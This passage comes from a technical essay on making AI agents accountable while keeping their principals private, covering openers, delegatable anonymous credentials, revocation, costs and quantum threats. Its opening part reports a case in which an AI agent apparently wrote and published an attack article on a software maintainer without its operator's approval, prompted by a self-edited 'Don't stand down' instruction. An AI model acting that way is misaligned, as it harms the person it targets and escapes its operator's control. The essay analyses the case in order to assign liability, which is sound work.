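|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% | The posts came too fast for a person to have written them, and the operator's own writing looked quite different |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator could send the agent messages throughout, and took six days to come forward |
| A person pretended to be an agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, the social network for agents |

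If the operator had registered in their own name, opening the signature would have revealed the same name in all three cases. To choose between them, a court would need the messages between the operator and the agent, and the history of the file that defined the agent's personality. That file contained lines such as "Don't stand down", and the agent could edit it. The operator did not know when that line appeared. It might have been the operator's idea or the result of the agent's repeated edits, and a dated, signed record of every change could have settled the question.

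If GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, had required a credential with an encrypted identity, Shambaugh could still have asked a court to have the opener reveal the operator's name, and then sued. The operator might also have supervised the agent more closely if they had known this was possible. Rate limits would not have helped, because one article did the damage. A public register would have given the name to Shambaugh at once, but also to everyone else. He had found clues to the operator's location and chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. His concern is a good argument for giving the name to a court rather than the public, although he calls more broadly for rules that make agents' owners traceable and liable.

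### What hardware, attestation and logs add

Better evidence would help courts get from the key holder to the responsible party, but much of it reveals more about honest users.

| Remedy | What it helps to show | What it leaves open | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in secure hardware | That nobody copied the key | Who was using the machine | The type of hardware |
| Attested runtime | That the registered program ran | Whether hidden text misled it | The program and its version |
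| Signed instructions | What the principal asked for | Whether the agent followed them | The principal's purposes and limits |
| Signed log | What the agent read and did | Why it did it | Nearly everything about the task |

Hardware keys would stop the kind of theft that O'Reilly warned about, because the key would not be in the configuration file for a thief to read. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) provides part of this protection with existing software. People prove in zero knowledge that they hold an ordinary certificate, such as one from a national identity scheme. The computer's built-in keychain makes the necessary signature, so the program that produces the proof never handles the private key.

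Bak proves several security properties, including that a holder cannot transfer the credential. Binding a key to a machine prevents copying, but an intruder who controls Alice's computer might still be able to request signatures from her keychain, and Alice could request them herself on a buyer's behalf. The design also publishes the certificate's expiry time, which could shrink Alice's anonymity set if few certificates expire at the same moment.

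An *attested runtime* is a protected environment whose hardware reports which program is running in it. Like BAID, it could show that nobody had swapped the agent's software. It would be less useful for the matplotlib agent, whose program may have worked as designed while its personality file changed, unless the report also covered that file.

Signed instructions are easy to produce and would settle many disputes. If Alice signs "buy a gift for at most $50" and her agent files refund claims, the mismatch supports her when she says she didn't ask for this. The signature needs a timestamp from someone else, because otherwise she could write harmless instructions afterwards. Vague instructions are much weaker evidence. The matplotlib operator often told the agent to respond as it saw fit, which proves neither that the operator ordered an attack nor that they tried to prevent one.

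Logs are the most useful evidence and the most intrusive. Alice can limit what her log reveals by keeping it herself and sending a timestamping service only a fresh commitment to it after each task. She can't alter the log later without detection, and the service learns only that a task took place. If the log is a Merkle tree, she can disclose one entry and prove that it was in the original log. However, a commitment doesn't prove that the log was complete or true when she committed to it.

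Alice would find it harder to prove that her agent did *not* do something. If a thief used a copy of her key, she would want to show that her agent's log contains no refund claims. With an ordinary log, she would have to show the court the whole log, including the clinic visit. A zero-knowledge proof that no entry matches the disputed claim would avoid this, but it would require more computation and add another complicated part that could fail.

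### Making the registered principal pay

The law could avoid much of this investigation by making Alice liable for everything signed with her key, whoever caused it. The shop would get its money quickly, and she could then try to recover the money from the thief, the website or the AI company. She would have a strong reason to protect the key and not to rent it out. Shambaugh's case would also be simpler, because the operator would be liable for the article whether or not they had ordered it.

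But strict liability would be harsh on someone whose agent misbehaves because of a flaw in the model, which only the developer can fix. Developers are best able to prevent such failures, but they would have less reason to do so unless principals could in practice recover their losses from them. Penalising the AI itself, as Arbel and colleagues propose for some cases, would require the "thick" identity that does not yet exist.

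A compromise would be to presume that Alice is liable and let her prove otherwise. Innocent principals would then often have to give up some privacy by disclosing their logs to defend themselves. If the sum were small, such as $30, many would rather pay it than show a court what their agent had been doing. A cap on liability for stolen keys, like the caps many countries apply to stolen payment cards, would reduce the pressure to disclose.

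No liability rule can recover money from a straw registrant who has none. Issuers could require insurance or a deposit for each agent. That would make it expensive for the recruiter to register 1,000 agents, but it would also be expensive for honest people with little money. A shared fund would cost each of them less. If one agent in 1,000 caused an uncollectable loss of $1,200 a year, an annual fee of $1.20 per agent would cover it, excluding administrative costs.

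### What the harmed party can do

He et al. accept that victims cannot unmask an agent themselves, and say that readers who find this unacceptable should reject their model. The burden is heaviest for people who never dealt with the agent. The refund shop has a signature to take to the authorities, but the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list has none, because any record would belong to the gym. A workable scheme should therefore let such people require a service to preserve its records, and let them ask an authority to open the relevant signature even if the service does not want to pursue the matter.

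Victims often need the agent to stop before anything else. An opener could forward a complaint to the principal without revealing the principal's identity to the victim, which would require much less evidence than disclosing a name. Anonymous contact partly worked for Shambaugh. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went inactive, but by then the article had been online for days, and he received no compensation.

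A compensation fund could pay victims before anyone is identified, as similar funds in many countries do for people injured by hit-and-run drivers. The fund would still have to check that a registered agent caused the harm, but the signature in the gym's records would be evidence of that even if nobody opened it. The fund could ask for the signature to be opened only when it had a realistic chance of recovering the money.

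## Whether the schemes can serve agents at scale

So far Alice has had one agent that deals with a few services. A busy agent might call services 1,000 times a day and hand parts of its work to sub-agents, and services might keep the records for decades.

### Sub-agents and their parent's key

Suppose Alice's agent (the parent) starts a child to choose a gift, and the child starts a grandchild to pay for it. It's easiest for all three to sign with the parent's key, as He and colleagues allow, but then a signature doesn't show which of them acted.

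Alice may be liable for all three anyway. But a shared key also gives the grandchild all of the parent's powers, when it only needs permission to spend $50. *Practical Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Equivalence Class Signatures* (Mir, Slamanig and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a manager who shares their signing key with a secretary. The secretary can then sign anything, and the manager can prevent this only by cancelling the key for both of them.

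Alternatively, each sub-agent can have its own key, and its parent can sign a statement giving it a narrower permission. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, combines identity, permissions and a record of who delegated to whom in one chain of tokens. A service can check every link, and Alice can cancel only the grandchild.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record that one company's agent (the parent) has delegated work to another company's agent (the child). In two of them, only the child's operator authorises the record, so a thief with the child's key could make it look as if another operator's agent had ordered the work. The third prevents this by also requiring the consent of the parent's operator.

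A visible chain exposes everyone in it, so the gift shop would see the parent's key as well as the grandchild's, and the clinic would see the same parent key above a different grandchild's. Giving sub-agents new keys therefore doesn't give Alice a separate identity for each task.

Current IETF work mostly concerns delegation chains in which the service can see the intermediate agents. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists ten requirements for delegation between organisations. Each step may only narrow the permission, and no agent along the way may change the principal's identity. A service must also be able to check the chain without contacting the organisation it came from, partly because that organisation would otherwise learn where its agent was active. Reece finds that no widely deployed mechanism does all this while also supporting revocation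 and audits. None of the ten requirements calls for hiding the intermediate agents from the service. The document is an individual draft and deliberately proposes no solution.

### Delegation without a visible chain

*Delegatable anonymous credentials* let the grandchild prove that its permission comes from a trusted issuer without revealing who passed it on. Mira Belenkiy, Jan Camenisch and colleagues showed in 2009 how to do this for chains of any length. Their method uses zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can refresh to look unrelated to the original. The parent refreshes the proof of its own credential, adds a proof that it has certified the child, and passes both on. The child does the same for the grandchild. The proof grows with each step, and Mir and colleagues consider the method too slow for practical use.

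In 2019, Elizabeth Crites and Anna Lysyanskaya found a simpler method that uses *mercurial signatures*. As they explain in *Mercurial Signatures for Variable-Length Messages* (2021), such a signature can be transformed to fit new versions of the signer's key and the message. Here the message is the next agent's public key.

Each agent has two secret numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the public key (g^x₁, g^x₂). Raising both parts to the same random power gives a fresh version of the key, which looks unrelated to the old one. The gift purchase then works as follows:

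1. The issuer signs the parent's key, the parent signs the child's, and the child signs the grandchild's. Each agent passes the signatures it has received down the chain.
2. Before paying, the grandchild makes a fresh version of all three keys.
3. It adapts the three signatures to the fresh keys.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret numbers behind the last key.

The shop checks the signatures one after another, starting from the issuer's known key. It learns who the issuer is and that the chain has three links.

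The third step works because of the equation that the shop checks. If the signer's key is (X₁, X₂), the signed key is (M₁, M₂) and the signature is (Z, Y), then, leaving out one further check,

e(Z, Y) = e(M₁, X₁) · e(M₂, X₂).

If the grandchild raises both parts of the signed key to the power m and both parts of the signer's key to the power r, the right side of the equation is raised to the power mr. Raising Z to the power mr makes the two sides equal again, and this requires none of the signer's secrets.

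The parent can still recognise its own key. Suppose its secret numbers are 2 and 3, so its public key is (g², g³). The grandchild raises both parts to a random power, say 5, and shows the shop (g¹⁰, g¹⁵). The parent takes the square root of the first part and the cube root of the second, and gets g⁵ from both. With a stranger's key, the two results would almost never match.

If Alice controls all three agents, this hardly matters. But if an AI company is the parent and delegates a credential to each customer, it could search any service's records for those customers. *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Mercurial Signatures With Stronger Privacy* (Griffy, Lysyanskaya and colleagues) fixes this by using a different base for each part of the key. The parent would then get g₁⁵ and g₂⁵, and could not tell that the exponents are equal. The bases come from a setup whose secrets nobody may keep.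 Many parties can contribute to the setup in turn, and it is safe if at least one of them is honest.

According to Mir and colleagues, Crites and Lysyanskaya's credentials also either lack attributes or reveal all of them. The scheme Mir and colleagues propose lets the holder choose which attributes to show, and lets whoever delegates a credential limit how many more times it can be delegated. But the presentation still grows with the length of the delegation chain.

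Two designs from late 2026 avoid this growth. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' *PCC* (2026), each delegation produces a proof that the previous proof was valid and that the new permission is no broader than the old one. The latest proof covers the whole chain, and its size was 7.3 KB for both one delegation and 16. The grandchild also doesn't learn how many agents came before it. A similar design in *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials from Legacy Credentials using Recursive zk-SNARKs* (Rometsch, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) works with ordinary ECDSA-signed credentials, so issuers would not have to change anything. Checking a credential takes 3.3 milliseconds, but delegating one takes 1.2 seconds, so a parent that started 100 sub-agents would need two minutes of computing.

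| | Shared key | Visible chain | Delegatable anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service sees | The parent's key | Every key in the chain | The issuer, and in some designs the length of the chain |
| Can sub-agents have narrower permissions? | No | Yes | Yes, in the newer designs |
| Can Alice cancel one sub-agent? | No | Yes | Only in some designs |
| Can investigators tell which sub-agent acted? | No | Yes | Only if the design adds a way to trace it |

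An anonymous chain creates a problem for schemes with an opener. Wang and colleagues let each agent drop attributes before passing a credential on, so a child agent could drop Alice's name. The designers would have to require agents to keep her hidden name at every step, which would also satisfy Reece's rule that nobody may change the principal. To find out which sub-agent acted, they would also have to encrypt its number.

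### How long a banned agent can continue

Alice's agent makes a call about every 86 seconds. If an issuer decides to ban it, the number of further calls that succeed depends on how services learn of the ban.

The simplest method is *short expiry*, where the issuer stops renewing the agent's credential. An agent with one-hour credentials can then continue for half an hour on average, but one that fetches a day's supply each morning could continue until the end of the day.

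An *accumulator* lets credentials last longer. It is one short public value, V, that stands for the whole set of valid credentials. The issuer has a secret number z, and an agent whose credential contains the number x holds a *witness*

W = V^(1/(z + x)).

The agent proves in zero knowledge that its witness fits the current V. To ban an agent, the issuer publishes that agent's x and a new V with the agent removed. The other agents use both values to update their witnesses.

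Small numbers show why the banned agent cannot do the same. Let z = 1 and V = g⁶⁰. Alice's agent has x = 2, so its witness is g²⁰, since 60 / (1 + 2) = 20. Bob's agent has x = 4 and the witness g¹². When the issuer bans Alice's agent, the new V is g²⁰. Bob's agent divides its old witness by the new V, and then divides the exponent by the difference between the banned number and its own:

(12 − 20) / (2 − 4) = 4.

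Its new witness is g⁴, which is correct because 20 / (1 + 4) = 4. Alice's agent cannot compute a new witness this way because it would have to divide by 2 − 2 = 0.

Publishing x doesn't expose Alice's earlier tasks, because her agent had never shown it to anyone. The vehicle system's published seeds, by contrast, link every certificate from the current week. *Proof-of-Concept for ZKPs* (2026), from the Swiss project on private electronic identity, reports that making and checking an accumulator proof took 0.01 seconds in total and that the proof was 0.7 KB. The main burden is that all other agents have to account for every ban.

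A *proof of non-revocation* can also use a list of banned credentials. In *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (Xie, Song and Cai, 2025), the issuer publishes a sorted list of the banned credentials' hashes. If the list contains 210, 480 and 790, an agent whose credential has the hash 532 proves that this hash lies between two neighbouring entries, without revealing which ones. If the issuer adds 532 to the list, the agent can no longer produce the proof. Presenting a credential takes about a second.

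Both methods fail if services accept old information. Xie and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier scheme, where an agent could go on using the data that had once proved it was valid. Services therefore need to set a maximum age for the accumulator or list they accept, and that age is the longest a banned agent can continue:

| Method | Longest time after the ban | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
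| Asking the issuer at every call | None | 0 |
| Accumulator or list at most 10 minutes old | 10 minutes | 7 |
| Credentials that last an hour | 1 hour | 42 |
| A day's credentials fetched in advance | 1 day | 1,000 |
| One-year credential with no check on the age of the proof | 1 year | 365,000 |

Asking the issuer for a credential's status is fastest, but the issuer would then see every service the agent visits. *ShadowPath* (2026) describes a way to check the status without revealing which credential is being checked.

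The table leaves out the time before the ban. Somebody has to open the false claim to find out which credential filed it before the issuer can remove x. If a tribunal takes three days, the agent can make another 3,000 calls. The shop can refuse the agent's pseudonym immediately, but only at that shop and for the current scope. Anonymous block lists avoid the wait for an opening, but they require more work as the list grows.

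Revocation is harder for anonymous chains. Acar and Nguyen built an accumulator for Belenkiy and colleagues' scheme in *Revocation for Delegatable Anonymous Credentials*. Griffy and colleagues consider it too inefficient and propose a public deny list for mercurial signatures. Agents register their keys anonymously in advance, and services reject any chain that contains a banned delegator. Banning the child would therefore also stop the grandchild, but not the parent. Wang and colleagues leave revocation for future work.

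### The cost of 1,000 calls a day

Recent measurements differ by a factor of several hundred, depending on the scheme and the hardware:

| Scheme | Hardware | Time to make | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA-RS credential with a hidden counter | Framework 16 laptop | 2.3 ms | 2.3 ms | – |
| BBS signature proof in a test wallet | Phone | 22 ms | – | 1 KB |
| BBS presentation | Smartwatch | 1.5 s | – | 1 KB |
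| Longfellow proof of one ECDSA signature | Mac with M4 chip | 16.7 ms | 10.3 ms | – |
| Longfellow proof over an identity document | Pixel 6 phone | 1.17 s | 0.68 s | 300 KB |
| Wang and colleagues' quantum-safe version | PC with Ryzen 7 9800X3D | 0.9 to 1.9 s | 3.8 ms | 158 KB |

The first row comes from the software of Orrù and colleagues, who built a credential for OONI, a project whose volunteers measure internet censorship. The credential proves that a volunteer's hidden count of past measurements is in a permitted range, then adds one to the count. An iPhone 16 was slightly faster than the laptop. The phone figure for BBS is from *ShadowPath*, and the smartwatch figure is from BALab's *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes* (2026). The sizes for BBS and the identity document are rough estimates by Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis.

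Longfellow is a Google library that makes zero-knowledge proofs about credentials that carry ordinary signatures. Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026) report in *libZK* that its speed for a single signature is now close to that of BBS. A proof about a whole document takes much longer. However, the Pixel 6 figures cited in *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025) are from 2024, and the library has since become more than 20% faster. In the last row, the check and size figures come from a different experiment than the proving time.

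A single agent making 1,000 calls a day could manage either scheme. The SIGMA-RS credential would take just over two seconds of computing a day for the agent and the same for the services. Proofs over an identity document would take the phone about 20 minutes and the services 11 minutes, and would add 300 MB of traffic.

A million such agents would make a billion calls a day. Checking the SIGMA-RS credentials would take 27 of those laptops running around the clock. Checking the document proofs would take the equivalent of 7,900 Pixel phones, and the proofs would add up to 300 terabytes a day. If agents proved themselves once per session of ten calls, these computing and data requirements would fall by 90%, but services would have weaker evidence about each call.

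Some methods of saving time are less effective when credentials expire quickly. Crescent, an alternative to Longfellow, does much of its work in advance, once per credential. For a mobile driving licence, this preparation takes 140 seconds and 1.1 GB on a workstation with an Intel Xeon W-2133 processor. At that speed, an agent that received a new credential of this kind every hour would spend 56 minutes a day on preparation.

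An agent that used a credential on Alice's phone would also have to prove that the phone's security chip was present. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Celi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in under 400 milliseconds, which would add less than seven minutes of computing a day.

### What a quantum computer could read later

A thief who copies the refund shop's records today can't read the encrypted names without the opener's secret key, v. But the opener has published V = gᵛ, and a large quantum computer could calculate v from it. That one calculation would be enough to decrypt every name that any agent had ever encrypted to that opener, including names in records stolen 20 years earlier.

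Most of the safeguards against a misbehaving opener don't help here. The attacker doesn't need the shares of v held by the three institutions, and can recalculate old keys even if they have been destroyed. A service can delete its records once the time limit for claims has passed, but it cannot delete a thief's copy. Exposure of the refund claims may not matter much after 20 years, but an old clinic visit could still embarrass Alice.

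Other parts of a presentation hold no secret for an attacker to extract, however powerful the computer:

| What the service stored | What a quantum computer could learn |
|---|---|
| A disguised BBS signature and proofs about hidden attributes | Nothing about the hidden attributes |
| A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Schnorr invented | Nothing beyond the statement it proved |
| A pseudonym derived from a scope | The agent's secret k, and so all its other pseudonyms |
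| An encrypted name, or a group signature from 2004 | Who the principal or member was |
| A chain of mercurial signatures | Which presentations used the same keys |

The last row follows from the way agents refresh their keys. With the secret numbers 2 and 3, one presentation might contain (g¹⁰, g¹⁵) and another (g⁸, g¹²). Someone with a quantum computer could recover the exponents and see that both pairs have the ratio 2 to 3. Griffy and colleagues use different bases, which would change the ratio, but it would still be the same in every presentation.

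Forgery is less urgent than decryption, because issuers could switch to a new signature before anyone builds a quantum computer that could forge BBS credentials. Once a record has been stolen, however, nobody can re-encrypt the name in it. Designers should therefore replace the encryption first and the pseudonyms next, and could leave the issuers' signatures until later.

### Quantum-safe replacements

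The best-known replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The US standard ML-DSA is a lattice signature scheme. It works well for ordinary short-lived certificates because signatures in its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, are only 2.4 KB each. Issuing 1,000 certificates a day would produce 2.4 MB of signatures.

Anonymous credentials take longer because the agent has to prove in zero knowledge that it holds a signature. Frigo and colleagues measured 858 milliseconds for this proof with an ML-DSA-44 signature on an M4 Mac, about 50 times as long as with ECDSA. At one proof per call, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would spend about 14 minutes a day on proofs. A group signature built this way would take even longer, because the agent would also have to encrypt its identity with a lattice method and prove that it had encrypted the right identity.

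Wang and colleagues' quantum-safe version relies on hash functions rather than lattices. Delegation takes about 1 second, compared with 4.7 seconds in their ordinary version, and checking takes a tenth of the time, but the proofs are more than 20 times as large.

Longfellow's own security also depends only on a hash function, SHA-256. A quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signatures that Longfellow makes proofs about, but stored proofs would stay private. Frigo and colleagues say that the EU and companies such as Apple and Google would rather not deploy new elliptic-curve schemes, a preference that counts against BBS.

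New mathematics also carries risks. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard that had been under public review since 2017. Their attack on its smallest version took about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure. SIKE relied on maps between elliptic curves, so its failure is little evidence against lattices. But in July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a signature standard, withdrew it after an attack found by AI. Agent software should therefore make it easy to replace one signature or encryption method with another. Orrù and colleagues warn that many credential systems mix their cryptography with the rest of the program, which makes such changes harder.

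### What designers can use today

| Demand | Software available now | Prototypes and designs |
|---|---|---|
| Telling sub-agents apart | Ordinary certificate chains, which expose every key | Delegatable anonymous credentials |
| Stopping a banned agent within an hour | Short-lived certificates | Deny lists for anonymous chains |
| 1,000 unlinkable calls a day | SIGMA-RS, where the issuer checks the credentials, and Longfellow | |
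| Privacy against later quantum attacks | Longfellow, for attributes the agent hides | Quantum-safe delegation, and encrypted names with a proof that they are correct |

The two main pieces of available software, Longfellow and SIGMA-RS, are already in fairly serious use or testing. Three security reviews of Longfellow found no problem with its zero-knowledge method, and the Internet Security Research Group has written a second, compatible version. The EU plans to include Longfellow as an experimental feature in its age-verification system. Orrù and colleagues used SIGMA-RS to rewrite Lox, which gives people in censored countries access to the Tor network. Tor has deployed Lox in an alpha version of its browser.

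For anyone who wants an opener now, the hardest problem is that the encrypted name has no practical quantum-safe version. Even the forensic trail, which runs on phones with a small overhead, uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Until a quantum-safe version is practical, a service that needs traceable agents could accept short-lived pseudonymous certificates. The records linking those certificates to Alice's name would be split between two institutions and kept out of the shop's files.
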